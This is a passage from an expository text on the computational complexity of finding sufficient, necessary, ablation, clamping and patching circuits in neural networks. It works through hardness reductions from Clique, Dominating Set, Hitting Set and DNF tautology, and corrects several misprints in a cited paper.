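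Even a complete proof that counting minimal circuits is hard would not show that finding one is hard. A single pass over the vertices of a graph finds a minimal vertex cover, but counting all the minimal vertex covers is #P-complete.

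## Circuits that must work on every input

A circuit that reproduces a network's output on one input may fail on another. The bounded global sufficient circuit problem is to find, given an MLP and a size limit u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input, or to report that none exists. The inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, so a network with n input neurons has 2^n possible inputs.

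Adolfi and colleagues prove that the yes-or-no version of this problem is Σp2-complete, one level above the NP-complete local version in the polynomial hierarchy. The extra difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to work on every input.

### The second quantifier

The local question is whether there is a circuit C that gives the right output on one known input, and a single run of C checks any proposal. The global question is:

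is there a circuit C such that, for every input x, C(x) = M(x)?

Here M is the whole network. For a given circuit C and input x, we can check whether C(x) = M(x) by running each once. The question is therefore in Σp2, the class of problems defined by a choice (here of C) followed by a "for all" (here over x) and a quick check.

The circuit alone is no longer enough evidence for a "yes", because someone still has to check it on every input. At a million inputs per second, that takes about 13 days for 40 input neurons and more than 36,000 years for 60. Showing that a circuit is wrong is easier, because it takes only one input on which the circuit and the network differ. Problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked evidence form the class coNP, just as problems whose "yes" answers have such evidence form NP.

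### From a tautology to a network

The hardness proof starts from logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of literals, which are variables or negated variables. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. For example,

x or (not x) or (x and y)

is a tautology with three terms. The last term is superfluous, because x or (not x) is already always true.

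The problem is to decide whether some k terms of a given tautology form a tautology on their own. It too consists of a choice followed by a check of all cases. Adolfi and colleagues cite a compendium by Schaefer and Umans (2002) for its Σp2-hardness when each term has three literals.

The reduction turns a tautology with v variables and t terms into a five-layer network. All connections have weight 1, except those into "not" neurons, which have weight −1.

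| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one for each variable | 0 | the input value |
| Variables | two for each variable: x and not-x | 0 for x, 1 for not-x | the variable's input neuron |
| Terms | one for each term | −2 for three literals | the variable neurons for its literals |
| Terms | one gadget neuron | −(v − 1) | all the variable neurons |
| Gated terms | one for each term | −1 | the term's neuron and the gadget neuron |
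| Output | one | 0 | all the gated term neurons |

That makes 3v + 2t + 2 neurons. A gated term neuron is a two-input AND gate, which outputs 1 only if its term is true and the gadget neuron outputs 1.

On any input, exactly one of the two neurons for each variable outputs 1, so the gadget neuron in the whole network always computes v − (v − 1) = 1. Every input also makes at least one term true, because the formula is a tautology. The network therefore outputs 1 on every input.

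Suppose a circuit lacks one variable neuron, say not-y. On any input with y = 0, neither neuron for y contributes, and the gadget neuron's sum is at most (v − 1) − (v − 1) = 0. All the gated terms are then 0 and so is the output, which is wrong. Every global sufficient circuit must therefore contain all 2v variable neurons. It must also contain the gadget neuron, because no gated term can be active without it.

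The gadget's only purpose is to force a circuit to keep the neurons for all literals, including those its terms don't use. Otherwise, the circuit could drop those neurons and include extra terms instead, so its size would no longer measure the number of terms.

The circuit can contain at most 3v + 2k + 2 neurons. The input, variable, gadget and output neurons take up 3v + 2 of these, leaving room for 2k more. A term contributes only if both its term neuron and its gated neuron are present, so the circuit can use at most k terms. It outputs 1 on every input exactly when those terms form a tautology. The network therefore has a global sufficient circuit within the size limit exactly when k terms are enough to form a tautology.

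Adolfi and colleagues print the gadget's bias as v − 1, but it should be −(v − 1). The printed bias breaks the reduction because, with three or more variables, it would by itself make the gadget neuron output at least 2, which is enough to activate a gated term neuron even if its term is false. A circuit with no variable neurons and no term neurons would then be sufficient. The paper's description of how the gadget should behave fits only −(v − 1), so this is a misprint and the theorem stands.

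### A network of 14 neurons

The tautology x or (not x) or (x and y) has two variables and three terms, so its network has 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 neurons. The terms have fewer than three literals, so their neurons need adjusted biases: 0 for x, 0 for not-x, and −1 for x-and-y. The gadget neuron also has bias −1.

With k = 2, the size limit is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. Removing the two neurons for the term x-and-y leaves a circuit of this size. On the input x = 1, y = 0, the variable neurons x and not-y output 1, the gadget neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the term x is true, and the output is 1. The other three inputs work the same way.

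No smaller circuit works on all four inputs, but smaller ones do work on some of them.

| Circuit | Neurons | Inputs on which it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14 | all four |
| Without the term x-and-y | 12 | all four |
| Only the term x, with variable neurons x, y and not-y | 9 | both inputs with x = 1 |
| Only the term x, with variable neurons x and y | 8 | x = 1, y = 1 |

The eight-neuron circuit is the smallest sufficient circuit for the input x = 1, y = 1. On its own it computes "x and y", but the network always outputs 1. The nine-neuron circuit computes x.

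The same construction shows that even checking a given circuit is hard. For any DNF formula with three literals per term, we can choose one of its variables, x, and add the terms x and not-x. The longer formula is a tautology, so its network always outputs 1. Removing the four neurons for the two added terms leaves a global sufficient circuit exactly when the original formula is also a tautology. Deciding whether it is one is coNP-complete, because the formula is a tautology exactly when its negation, an instance of 3-SAT, cannot be made true.

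Adolfi and colleagues call counting global sufficient circuits #P-complete in their main text, but their appendix proves only that it is #P-hard. The missing step is again a quick check of each proposed solution, which is impossible here unless P equals NP.

### What Σp2-completeness rules out

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Because the local circuit problem is in NP, a fast procedure can translate it into a single query for a SAT solver. The obvious translation of the global problem needs a separate copy of the circuit's computation for every input. Ten input neurons require 1,024 copies, which is manageable, but 60 require more than 10^18.

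A polynomial-time procedure for translating a Σp2-complete problem into a single SAT query is unlikely to exist. NP and Σp2 are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". If such a procedure existed, Σp2 would equal NP, and all the higher levels would collapse into NP too. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (de Haan and Szeider, 2013) calls such a collapse unexpected, though nobody has ruled it out.

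A solver may still be useful for the global problem. It can alternate between two queries, one that proposes a circuit and one that looks for an input on which that circuit fails. The completeness result gives no reason to expect this to take few rounds in the worst case.

### Parameters for the global problem

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the global problem is W[1]-hard for the same twelve parameters as the local one. They reuse the network from the Clique reduction, whose single input neuron allows only two inputs. The circuits built from cliques output 0 on input 0, as the network does. Checking a circuit on every input takes only one more run than checking it on one input, so all the difficulty comes from choosing the neurons.

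The proof is correct, but W[1]-hardness cannot show that the global problem is harder than the local one. De Haan and Szeider point out that almost all commonly used parameterised classes, including the W classes, lie within para-NP. Para-NP contains the problems that can be translated into a single SAT query by an fpt-reduction, which may take f(k) · n^c time instead of polynomial time. For problems outside para-NP, they define classes between para-NP and para-Σp2, the parameterised version of Σp2.

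The parameterised complexity of the global problem depends on the parameter. The tautology reduction always produces a network with five layers, one output neuron and weights of 1, 0 or −1, however long the formula is. The problem therefore remains Σp2-complete with depth, number of outputs and largest weight all fixed, which makes it para-Σp2-complete for these parameters. Adolfi and colleagues list only W[1]-hardness in their table of results, but this much stronger result follows directly from their construction.

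Circuit size behaves differently as a parameter, because every circuit must keep all the input neurons. A circuit of at most 10 neurons, one of them the output, has at most 9 input neurons and so at most 512 inputs to check. With a size bound of u, there are fewer than 2^u inputs, so a SAT query with one copy of the computation per input has size at most 2^u times a polynomial. The problem parameterised by circuit size is therefore in para-NP.

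That is of limited help, because a sufficient circuit must have at least as many neurons as the network has inputs, which is 784 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. A more natural parameter would be k, the number of hidden neurons in the circuit, with input and output neurons not counted. The problem is then hard even for k = 0. Suppose the network computes a logical formula and its output neuron has bias 0. With no hidden neurons, the circuit always outputs 0, which is correct on every input exactly when the formula can never be true. Deciding whether a formula can never be true is coNP-complete. With k as the parameter, the problem is therefore not in XP unless P equals NP, and not in para-NP unless NP equals coNP.

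This version of the circuit problem is in De Haan and Szeider's class ∃ᵏ∀*. The class is defined by the problem of deciding whether k variables from a first group can be set to true so that a formula holds for every setting of a second group, which may be arbitrarily large. In the circuit problem, the first group represents the hidden neurons and the second represents the inputs. It remains to be shown whether the circuit problem is also as hard as every other problem in the class.

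They also define classes of the form ∃*∀ᵏ, in which the choice is unrestricted but the "for all" covers only settings with k ones. These would suit the problem of finding a circuit of any size that works on all sparse inputs, such as those with exactly five of a thousand features present. Adolfi and colleagues cite the journal version, *Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP* (2017), in connection with SAT solvers, but don't use its classes for the global problem.

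### When the choice disappears

A question of the form "is there a choice such that, for all cases, a condition holds?" isn't necessarily Σp2-complete. The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example that looks much like the circuit problem. It considers removing inputs, such as sensors or form fields, from a fixed decision system. A set of inputs is sufficient if some rule can recover the system's original decision from those inputs alone in every admissible case.

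If all combinations of input values are admissible, the smallest sufficient set is unique and contains exactly the inputs that can change the decision when they change on their own. Because there are no alternative smallest sets to choose between, deciding whether k inputs suffice is only coNP-complete. Even checking whether a single input can be left out is coNP-complete when a compact logical circuit describes the system.

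When some combinations of input values never occur, there is again a choice of what to remove. For example, if two sensors always agree, either can be removed, but not both. Simas proves that finding a sufficient set within a size limit is then Σp2-complete.

Neurons differ from inputs in this respect. Removing an input only hides information, so any rule may recover the decision from the remaining inputs, whereas removing a neuron changes the computation itself, and the rest of the network has to produce the right output as it stands. A network can therefore have different sufficient circuits even if all input combinations are admissible. For example, the tautology x or (not x) or y or (not y) gives a network of 16 neurons with two global sufficient circuits of 12 neurons each, one using the terms x and not-x and the other using y and not-y. The neurons that the two circuits share include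 none of these terms, so on their own they always output 0.

Simas states that selecting inputs is a different task from selecting a neural circuit, so the preprint's theorems neither strengthen nor weaken the result for circuits. However, they show that the Σp2-hardness of the global problem depends on having a real choice between circuits.

### Interpretability illusions

A circuit or other simplified model sometimes matches a network on test data but fails on other data. Adolfi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, after experiments by Friedman and colleagues. They argue that the gap in complexity between the local and global problems "partly explains" such illusions. In their overview of results, they make the stronger claim that this gap "explains" the illusions, together with the properties of quasi-minimal circuits, in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable.

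Much of the phenomenon follows from the definitions alone. A circuit that is sufficient on some inputs need not be sufficient on others, even if P equals NP. Suppose that x is 1 in all the test data for the network of 14 neurons. An exact search for the smallest circuit that passes the tests returns the nine-neuron circuit, which is wrong on half of all inputs. More computing power would not help, because the search is already exact.

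Searching for the smallest circuit can make such failures more likely. A globally sufficient circuit passes any set of tests, so the smallest circuit that passes a given set is never larger than the smallest globally sufficient one. When it is smaller, an exact search for the smallest passing circuit always returns one that fails on some untested input.

Simas gives a practical example, a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with one of four values. On the 510 distinct images held out from training, 11 blocks are enough to recover all the tree's predictions. Recovering them on all 4^16 possible inputs (about 4.3 billion) takes 15 blocks. Four of the five blocks outside the chosen 11 are needed because, for each one, two inputs differ only in that block and get different predictions.

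This classifier is a tree and the removed parts are inputs, so the example isn't evidence about neural circuits, but it separates the two explanations well. The global question was easy to answer because the tree has only 121 leaves, and comparing them covers all 4.3 billion combinations. Computational hardness therefore can't explain why the 11 blocks fail outside the test data.

Complexity theory explains why researchers can't simply avoid illusions by solving the global problem. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find a small global circuit in every network, or even confirm that a given circuit is one. Researchers therefore have to rely on tests, which leave room for illusions. The coNP-hardness of checking a circuit is enough for this argument. The Σp2-hardness of finding one also rules out an efficient translation into a single SAT query, unless NP equals coNP, in which case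 Σp2 is the same as NP. But even an NP-complete problem would have no general efficient method unless P equals NP.

The argument also has little bearing on illusions that a second data set exposes. Adolfi and colleagues define a local circuit as one that works on a finite set of known inputs, so a circuit that must work on both data sets is still local. Finding it remains in NP, and checking it takes one run per example. If the first data set was too narrow, the remedy is better data, and the difference between NP and Σp2 is irrelevant.

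Researchers also don't always need a circuit to be sufficient on every input. A circuit for indirect object identification needs to work on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, but it can fail on French poetry or random characters. Simas makes a similar reservation about the digit classifier, since some of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like handwriting. A researcher could instead require the circuit to work on all inputs that meet a stated condition, such as having a particular sentence structure. If the condition is easy to check, the problem stays in Σp2. It is no easier in general, because the condition may admit every input.

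## Disabling or fixing neurons to change an output

A sufficient circuit reproduces a behaviour on its own, but switching a behaviour off requires a different search, for neurons whose loss changes the output while the rest of the network keeps running. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a transformer that fills in number puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, the researchers took the neuron or neurons tied to the cell the model was about to fill and set them to their average activation. Across 1,000 such boards, the probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59, while the score of the other cell's digit barely changed.

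Those researchers already knew which neurons to test. Adolfi and colleagues define three problems for someone who still has to find them. The task in each is to find a set of at most k neurons, given an MLP, an input and the number k.

- **Ablation:** removing the neurons changes the network's output.
- **Clamping:** fixing the neurons at a given value changes the network's output.
- **Necessary circuit:** every sufficient circuit contains at least one of the neurons.

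Neither ablation nor clamping may target the output neuron, since that would be a trivial solution to both problems. Ablation must also leave at least one path from an input neuron to the output neuron. In the global versions of both problems, the output must change on every possible input.

Adolfi and colleagues list these results:

| Problem | Local version | Global version | W[1]-hard for these parameters together |
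|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | NP-complete | in Σp2, NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, largest bias, k |
| Clamping | NP-complete | in Σp2, NP-hard | depth, outputs, largest weight, largest bias, k |
| Necessary circuit | in Σp2, NP-hard | in Σp2, NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, k |

The parameter lists differ because the proofs use different networks.

Local ablation and clamping are in NP because one run of the altered network is enough to check a proposed set. Trying every set is as impractical as it is for sufficient circuits, so researchers who search exhaustively first reduce the number of candidate neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a search in three small language models for the fewest neurons that flip an answer when their activations are replaced with those from a related question. The search covered all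 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The smallest subset that worked had between 1 and 8 neurons, depending on the model and the question. A smaller one might still exist among the neurons left out.

### Removing suppressors

The first hardness proof for ablation is a reduction from Clique. As before, m = k(k − 1)/2 is the number of edges in a clique of k vertices. The network contains two neurons for each vertex, here called a suppressor and a driver, which have opposing effects on a third neuron, the regulator.

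| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | 1 | the input value, with weight 0 |
| Pairs | a suppressor and a driver for each vertex | 0 | the input neuron, with weight 1 |
| Regulators | one for each vertex | 0 | its suppressor with weight −2, its driver with weight 1 |
| Edges | one for each edge | −1 | the regulators of its two ends, with weight 1 |
| Output | one | −(m − 1) | all the edge neurons, with weight 1 |

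The input neuron, suppressors and drivers output 1 for every input, so each regulator computes max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. No edge neuron is active and the network outputs 0. Removing a suppressor stops it from cancelling its driver, so the regulator outputs 1.

For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, and with k = 3, the network has 14 neurons and the output neuron has bias −2.

| | Whole network | Without suppressors a and b | Without all three suppressors |
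|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators a, b, c | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Edge neurons ab, ac, bc | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum at the output neuron | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the graph lacked the edge ac, removing all three suppressors would give a sum of 2 − 2 = 0, and the output would stay at 0.

In general, the output changes only if at least m edge neurons become active. An edge neuron is active only if the regulators at both its ends are active, which requires removing their suppressors. Removing any other hidden neuron never raises the sum. So k removals change the output exactly when the graph has m edges among k vertices, which makes those vertices a clique. Unlike the reduction for sufficient circuits, this one doesn't require the graph to have at least m edges, because the whole network outputs 0 for any graph.

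The drivers make the proof work under both the detailed definition in the appendix, which rules out removing the single input neuron, and the shorter one in the main text, which doesn't. Without drivers, each regulator could be a NOT gate with bias 1 and weight −1 from its suppressor, and it would behave the same way as long as the input neuron was present. But removing the input neuron would silence all the suppressors and switch on every regulator. With drivers, the removal silences the drivers too, and the output stays at 0.

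The network always has five layers, one input and one output, and its largest bias depends only on k. Adolfi and colleagues give the largest weight as 1, but the suppressors' connections have weight −2, so the largest absolute weight is 2. The proof still works because 2 is also a constant. Ablation is therefore W[1]-hard for all six parameters in the table.

### Removing a dominating set

A second reduction, from Dominating Set, gives a stronger result than the paper draws from it. Its network has four layers:

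| Layer | Neurons | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one for each vertex | always 1 |
| Neighbourhoods | one for each vertex | AND of the input neurons for the vertex and its neighbours |
| Negations | one for each vertex | NOT of the vertex's neighbourhood neuron |
| Output | one | AND of all the negation neurons |

In the whole network, every neighbourhood neuron outputs 1, and every negation neuron and the output neuron output 0. Changing the network's output requires every neighbourhood neuron to output 0, which happens if each has at least one of its inputs disabled. The vertices whose input neurons are disabled must then include, for each vertex, either that vertex or one of its neighbours, so they form a dominating set.

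In the graph from the introduction, A, B and C are all joined to one another, and D is joined only to C. Its network has 13 neurons. Without the input neuron for C, the neighbourhood neuron for D computes 1 − 1 = 0, and the other three neighbourhood neurons also drop to 0. All four negation neurons then output 1, and the output neuron computes 4 − 3 = 1. Removing the input neuron for A instead does not affect D's neighbourhood neuron, so D's negation neuron stays at 0 and the output neuron computes 3 − 3 = 0.

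The printed proof omits one case. It assumes that a neighbourhood neuron can become inactive only by losing an input, but the neuron itself could also be removed. The reduction still holds because each vertex belongs to its own neighbourhood, so removing its input neuron instead has at least the same effect. Replacing every removed neighbourhood neuron with the corresponding input neuron gives a set that is no larger and consists only of vertices.

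The reduction from Dominating Set leaves k unchanged and always produces a network with four layers, one output and weights of 1, −1 or 0. Dominating Set is W[2]-hard, so **ablation is W[2]-hard for depth, number of outputs, largest weight and k taken together.** Adolfi and colleagues don't list this result because they use the reduction only to show that approximate answers are also hard to find. The number of input neurons and the largest bias grow with the graph, so the proof doesn't show hardness when either is a parameter.

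W[2]-hardness adds little to W[1]-hardness in practice, but it would still rule out an FPT algorithm if FPT turned out to equal W[1] but not W[2].

### Changing the output on every input

The Clique network ignores its input, so if disabling a set of neurons flips the output on one input, it flips the output on all of them. The same reduction therefore shows that global ablation is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues place it in Σp2 for the same reason as the global sufficient circuit problem.

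The paper's discussion describes the ablation and clamping problems as NP-complete right after mentioning both the local and global variants, but its table correctly lists only the local ones as NP-complete. The reason can be seen in a network that computes a given DNF formula, with the result in a neuron f in the last hidden layer. Another neuron in that layer, s, has bias 1 and no incoming connections, and the output neuron computes f − s with bias 0.

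The neuron s always outputs 1. The OR at the end of the formula finishes with a NOT gate, so f never exceeds 1. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input, and removing any one neuron other than s does not change this. Without s, the network outputs the value of the formula. There is therefore a single neuron whose removal changes the output on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete.

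Global ablation is coNP-hard even for k = 1. It can't be in NP unless NP equals coNP, and with k as the parameter it isn't even in XP unless P equals NP. The local problem with k = 1 can be solved by running the network once per neuron. Clamping a neuron to 0 has the same effect as removing it, so global clamping is just as hard as global ablation.

A researcher may only need the output to change on at least one input, rather than on every input. This version of the problem is back in NP, because the set of neurons and one such input together are short evidence that is easy to check.

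### Clamping with one hidden layer

For clamping, Adolfi and colleagues again reduce from Clique, using a network of only three layers. The input layer has one neuron per vertex, each with bias −2. The hidden layer has one neuron per edge, each with bias −1. The output neuron has bias −(m − 1). Each vertex neuron connects to the neurons for its edges, and each edge neuron connects to the output, all with weight 1. Clamped neurons are fixed at 1.

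The vertex neurons have a bias of −2, so they output 0 whether their input is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 0 on every input. Clamping the vertex neurons of a clique to 1 activates the m edge neurons between them, which changes the output to 1. The depth, number of outputs and largest weight are constant, and the largest bias depends only on k.

The next claim in the printed proof is that any k clamped neurons that change the output must be the vertices of a clique. This is wrong for k = 3, because a triangle has as many edges as vertices, so three edge neurons can be clamped directly instead. For example, a path of four vertices, a to d, has the edges ab, bc and cd and contains no triangle, but clamping its three edge neurons to 1 gives a sum of 3 − 2 = 1 and flips the output. The reduction therefore turns a "no" instance of Clique into a "yes" instance of clamping.

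Requiring k to be at least 4 repairs it. Suppose someone clamps p vertex neurons and q edge neurons, with p + q at most k. Then at most p(p − 1)/2 + q edge neurons output 1, and the output changes only if there are at least m of them. For k = 4, m is 6:

| Vertex neurons clamped | Edge neurons clamped | Most edge neurons that can be active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
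| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only four vertex neurons can reach 6, and only if all the edges between them exist. The same holds for larger k. With q = k − p, the bound is a convex function of p, so for p below k it is largest either at p = 0, where it is k, or at p = k − 1, where it is m − k + 2. Both values are smaller than m when k is at least 4.

The proof can leave out the smaller values because the reduction can solve those cases itself in polynomial time, by checking all triples of vertices for a triangle, and then return a fixed network with the same answer. Clamping is therefore NP-complete, and W[1]-hard for the listed parameters, in networks with one hidden layer.

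However, this hardness depends on being allowed to clamp input neurons. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron adds its own term to the final sum, independently of the others. If only hidden neurons can be clamped, a single run is enough to compute how much clamping each one would change its term, so the best choice is the k neurons with the largest changes in the right direction. With two hidden layers the problem becomes hard again, because the vertex neurons can be placed in the first.

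Adolfi and colleagues reuse the Dominating Set network to analyse clamping, with neurons fixed at 0. This is the same as ablating them, so clamping is also W[2]-hard when parameterised by depth, number of outputs, largest weight and k.

### Sets that every sufficient circuit meets

A necessary circuit gives a stronger guarantee than an ablation set. It is a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit to act as a backup. Ramaswamy called such sets vital in his work on animal brains.

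The name "necessary circuit" is slightly misleading, because the individual neurons need not be necessary. In one place, Adolfi and colleagues describe necessary circuits as the neurons shared by all minimal sufficient circuits, but their formal problem only requires a set that shares at least one neuron with each. If a network has two sufficient circuits with no hidden neurons in common, a pair with one hidden neuron from each is a necessary circuit, even though neither neuron is necessary by itself.

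As printed, the problem has a trivial solution. Every sufficient circuit includes all the network's input and output neurons, so a set containing only the output neuron intersects every such circuit, and the answer is "yes" for every network and every k. The problem is hard only if the set must be chosen from hidden neurons. This is clearly the intended version, since the proof considers only hidden neurons.

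With that restriction, a reduction from Hitting Set works. Hitting Set is the problem of finding k elements such that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them.

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | 1 | the input value, with weight 0 |
| Elements | one for each element | 0 | the input neuron |
| Sets | one for each set c | −(\|c\| − 1) | the neurons for the elements of c |
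| Output | one | 0 | all the set neurons |

Here |c| is the number of elements in c, and all connections between neurons have weight 1. A set neuron is an AND gate that outputs 1 only if all its elements are present. One active set neuron makes the output 1, so every sufficient circuit contains some set neuron and all its elements.

The paper prints the bias as −|c|. With that bias, a set neuron would compute |c| − |c| = 0 and the network would output 0. Every circuit would then be sufficient, including the one with no hidden neurons. No set of hidden neurons can intersect that circuit, so the answer would always be "no". In the paper's description of the run, the set neurons output 1, which fits a bias of −(|c| − 1).

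One example has the elements a, b, c and d and the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The network has nine neurons, and each set gives one minimal sufficient circuit with three hidden neurons, such as a, b and the set neuron ab. No hidden neuron is in all three circuits. Every set contains b or c, so the neurons for b and c form a necessary circuit for k = 2. A necessary circuit may also contain set neurons, but the neuron for any element of a set can replace that set's neuron, because every sufficient circuit that relies on the set neuron also contains all the set's elements. A necessary circuit of at most k neurons therefore exists exactly when some k elements include at least one from every set.

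The network has four layers, one input, one output and weights of at most 1, and k is unchanged. The paper concludes that the problem is W[1]-hard for these parameters, although it notes that Hitting Set is W[2]-hard. The reduction therefore proves **W[2]-hardness for depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight and k.**

The largest bias can also be bounded by a constant. It grows with the sets only because the gates use whole numbers. If n is the size of the largest set, dividing each set neuron's bias and incoming weights by n makes an active set neuron output 1/n instead of 1. The sum at the output neuron is still above 0 exactly when some set neuron is active, and no weight or bias exceeds 1. Since the definition of the MLP allows any rational number, limits on the size of weights and biases restrict little here. A limit on their number of digits, as in the work of Barceló and colleagues,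 would be more meaningful.

### When ablation is enough to prove necessity

In the Hitting Set network, ablation and necessity coincide. All the weights are positive or 0, so removing neurons never raises a sum. If the network outputs 0 without a certain set of hidden neurons, every smaller circuit that avoids the set outputs 0 too, and the set is necessary. The network therefore proves ablation W[2]-hard for all six parameters in the table, including the number of inputs and the largest bias. (Ablation must leave a path from input to output. Using the neighbourhoods of a graph as the sets ensures this if k is smaller than the number of vertices, because each remaining vertex still feeds the neuron for its own neighbourhood.)

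The two problems can have different solutions when a network contains inhibition. Every necessary set of hidden neurons solves the ablation problem, because the network that remains is not sufficient, but a set that solves the ablation problem may not be necessary. In the seven-neuron network from the section on single inputs, s solves the ablation problem for k = 1 but isn't a necessary circuit, because the circuit that leaves out p, q and s is sufficient. Only the hidden neurons r and t are necessary on their own.

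*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search in transformers that ranks components and looks for the smallest number of top-ranked ones whose removal changes a prediction. Binary search would find that number in few tests, but only if a changed prediction stays changed as more components are removed. Ablation does not guarantee this, because removing some components alters what the remaining ones compute.

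Without the guarantee, confirming that a set is necessary means ruling out every sufficient circuit that avoids it, so the local problem is placed in Σp2 rather than NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove only NP-hardness as a lower bound, so the problem isn't known to be Σp2-complete.

The paper gives two conflicting definitions of the global version. In the main text, the chosen neurons must include at least one from every circuit that works on all inputs. In the appendix, they must include at least one from every circuit that works on any one input, which is a much stronger requirement. The appendix version is in Σp2, because "for every input and every circuit" counts as a single "for all". The main-text version also requires checking whether each circuit works on all inputs, which adds another quantifier alternation and seems to put the problem one level higher, in Σp3. The NP-hardness proof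 covers both versions, because the network it constructs from Hitting Set ignores its input.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) call necessary sets "blocking sets". A test of circuits is monotonic, in their terms, if any circuit that passes it still passes after gaining components. They prove that, under such a test, the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest circuit that passes, and the smallest set that shares a component with every passing circuit is a smallest blocking set.

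This gives lower bounds on the size of the smallest circuit, which can rise as larger blocking sets are considered. The network for {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d} has five blocking sets of two hidden neurons and none of one. The pair b and c includes a neuron from each of the five, and no single neuron belongs to all of them, so every sufficient circuit has at least two hidden neurons. But b and c are not a circuit, because without a set neuron nothing reaches the output. The three set neurons ab, bc and cd form a blocking set that contains neither b nor c. When the blocking sets of three neurons are also considered, at least three neurons are needed to include one from every blocking set. The neurons b, c and bc do this, and they form a smallest sufficient circuit.

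Hadad and colleagues used this method on image classifiers, searching only for blocking sets of up to three components. They could check each set with a single test of the network without it, because their test was monotonic. To make it monotonic, they required a circuit's output to stay close to the network's for every input in a region, even when the components outside the circuit took any activations in the range that a region at least as large can produce. They also had to assume that mixing activations from different inputs never gives a combination outside that range.

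## Patching activations from one input into another

Ablation and clamping set neurons to a value that someone has to choose, whereas activation patching copies the values from another input, y, in three steps:

1. Run the network on y and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Run it on a second input, x, that gives a different output.
3. Run it on x again, but overwrite a chosen set of neurons with the values recorded on y. Later neurons compute as usual from whatever they receive.

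If the third run gives the model's output for y, the chosen neurons carry enough of the difference between the two inputs to determine the output.

Patching avoids the arbitrary value of zero, and it also leaves out whatever the two inputs have in common. The two sentences about Anna and Tom both need English grammar, so the neurons that handle grammar have similar activations on both, and patching them changes little. Setting those neurons to zero could completely ruin the model's output and make them look responsible for "Anna".

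Unrealistic activation values can give misleading results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of making the second input for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small: swapping a name, and adding random noise to the model's representation of the name. With noise, one attention head (a transformer component that moves information between words) appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. Swapping names did not produce this anomaly. The experiment tested noise rather than zeros, but both introduce values that would not normally occur in the network. Patching reduces this risk but does not remove it, since mixing activations from x and y may produce a combination that no single input would.

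Some researchers use "patching" more loosely. Hadad and colleagues, for example, also use it for fixing everything outside a circuit at zero or at average values.

### The formal problem

The bounded local circuit patching problem takes an MLP, an input y, a set X of other inputs and a number k. The task is to find a set of at most k neurons such that, for every x in X, running the network on x with those neurons set to their activations on y gives the same output as running it on y. If no such set exists, the task is to report that.

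In their main text, Adolfi and colleagues define the problem so that the output neuron can be one of the k patched neurons. This makes the problem trivial, because patching the output neuron always gives the output of y. The definition in their appendix avoids this by allowing only hidden neurons to be patched. In both definitions, the neurons outside the patch keep their activations from x. Taken literally, this means that an unpatched output neuron would keep its old value whatever else was patched. The proof instead recomputes the unpatched neurons, as in step 3.

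Even if only hidden neurons can be patched, a solution always exists when k is large enough. Patching an entire hidden layer works because everything after it depends only on that layer. The smallest patch is therefore never larger than the narrowest hidden layer, and the hard part is finding out whether far fewer neurons would be enough.

### The reduction from Dominating Set

The hardness proof is a reduction from Dominating Set. The network it constructs resembles the one in the second ablation proof, but has an extra layer of vertex neurons because a patch may contain only hidden neurons. For a graph with n vertices, the network has 4n + 1 neurons.

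| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one for each vertex | 0 | the input value |
| Vertices | one for each vertex | 0 | the vertex's input neuron |
| Neighbourhoods | one for each vertex | −d, where d is its number of neighbours | the vertex neurons for the vertex and its neighbours |
| Negations | one for each vertex | 1 | the vertex's neighbourhood neuron, with weight −1 |
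| Output | one | −(n − 1) | all the negation neurons |

All other connections have weight 1. The input x is all 1s and the input y is all 0s. The limit on the patch is the same k as in the graph problem. Each neighbourhood neuron is an AND gate, so it outputs 1 on x. Its negation neuron then outputs 0, and so does the network. On y, all these values are reversed, so the network outputs 1.

(Adolfi and colleagues print the weight into the negation neurons as 1, but a NOT gate needs −1, which is also what their description of the two runs implies.)

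Suppose the graph is a path of five vertices, a to e, with the edges ab, bc, cd and de. The network has 21 neurons, and the output neuron has bias −4. The table lists the activations in the order a to e.

| | Run on y | Run on x | x with b and d patched | x with a and c patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex neurons | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
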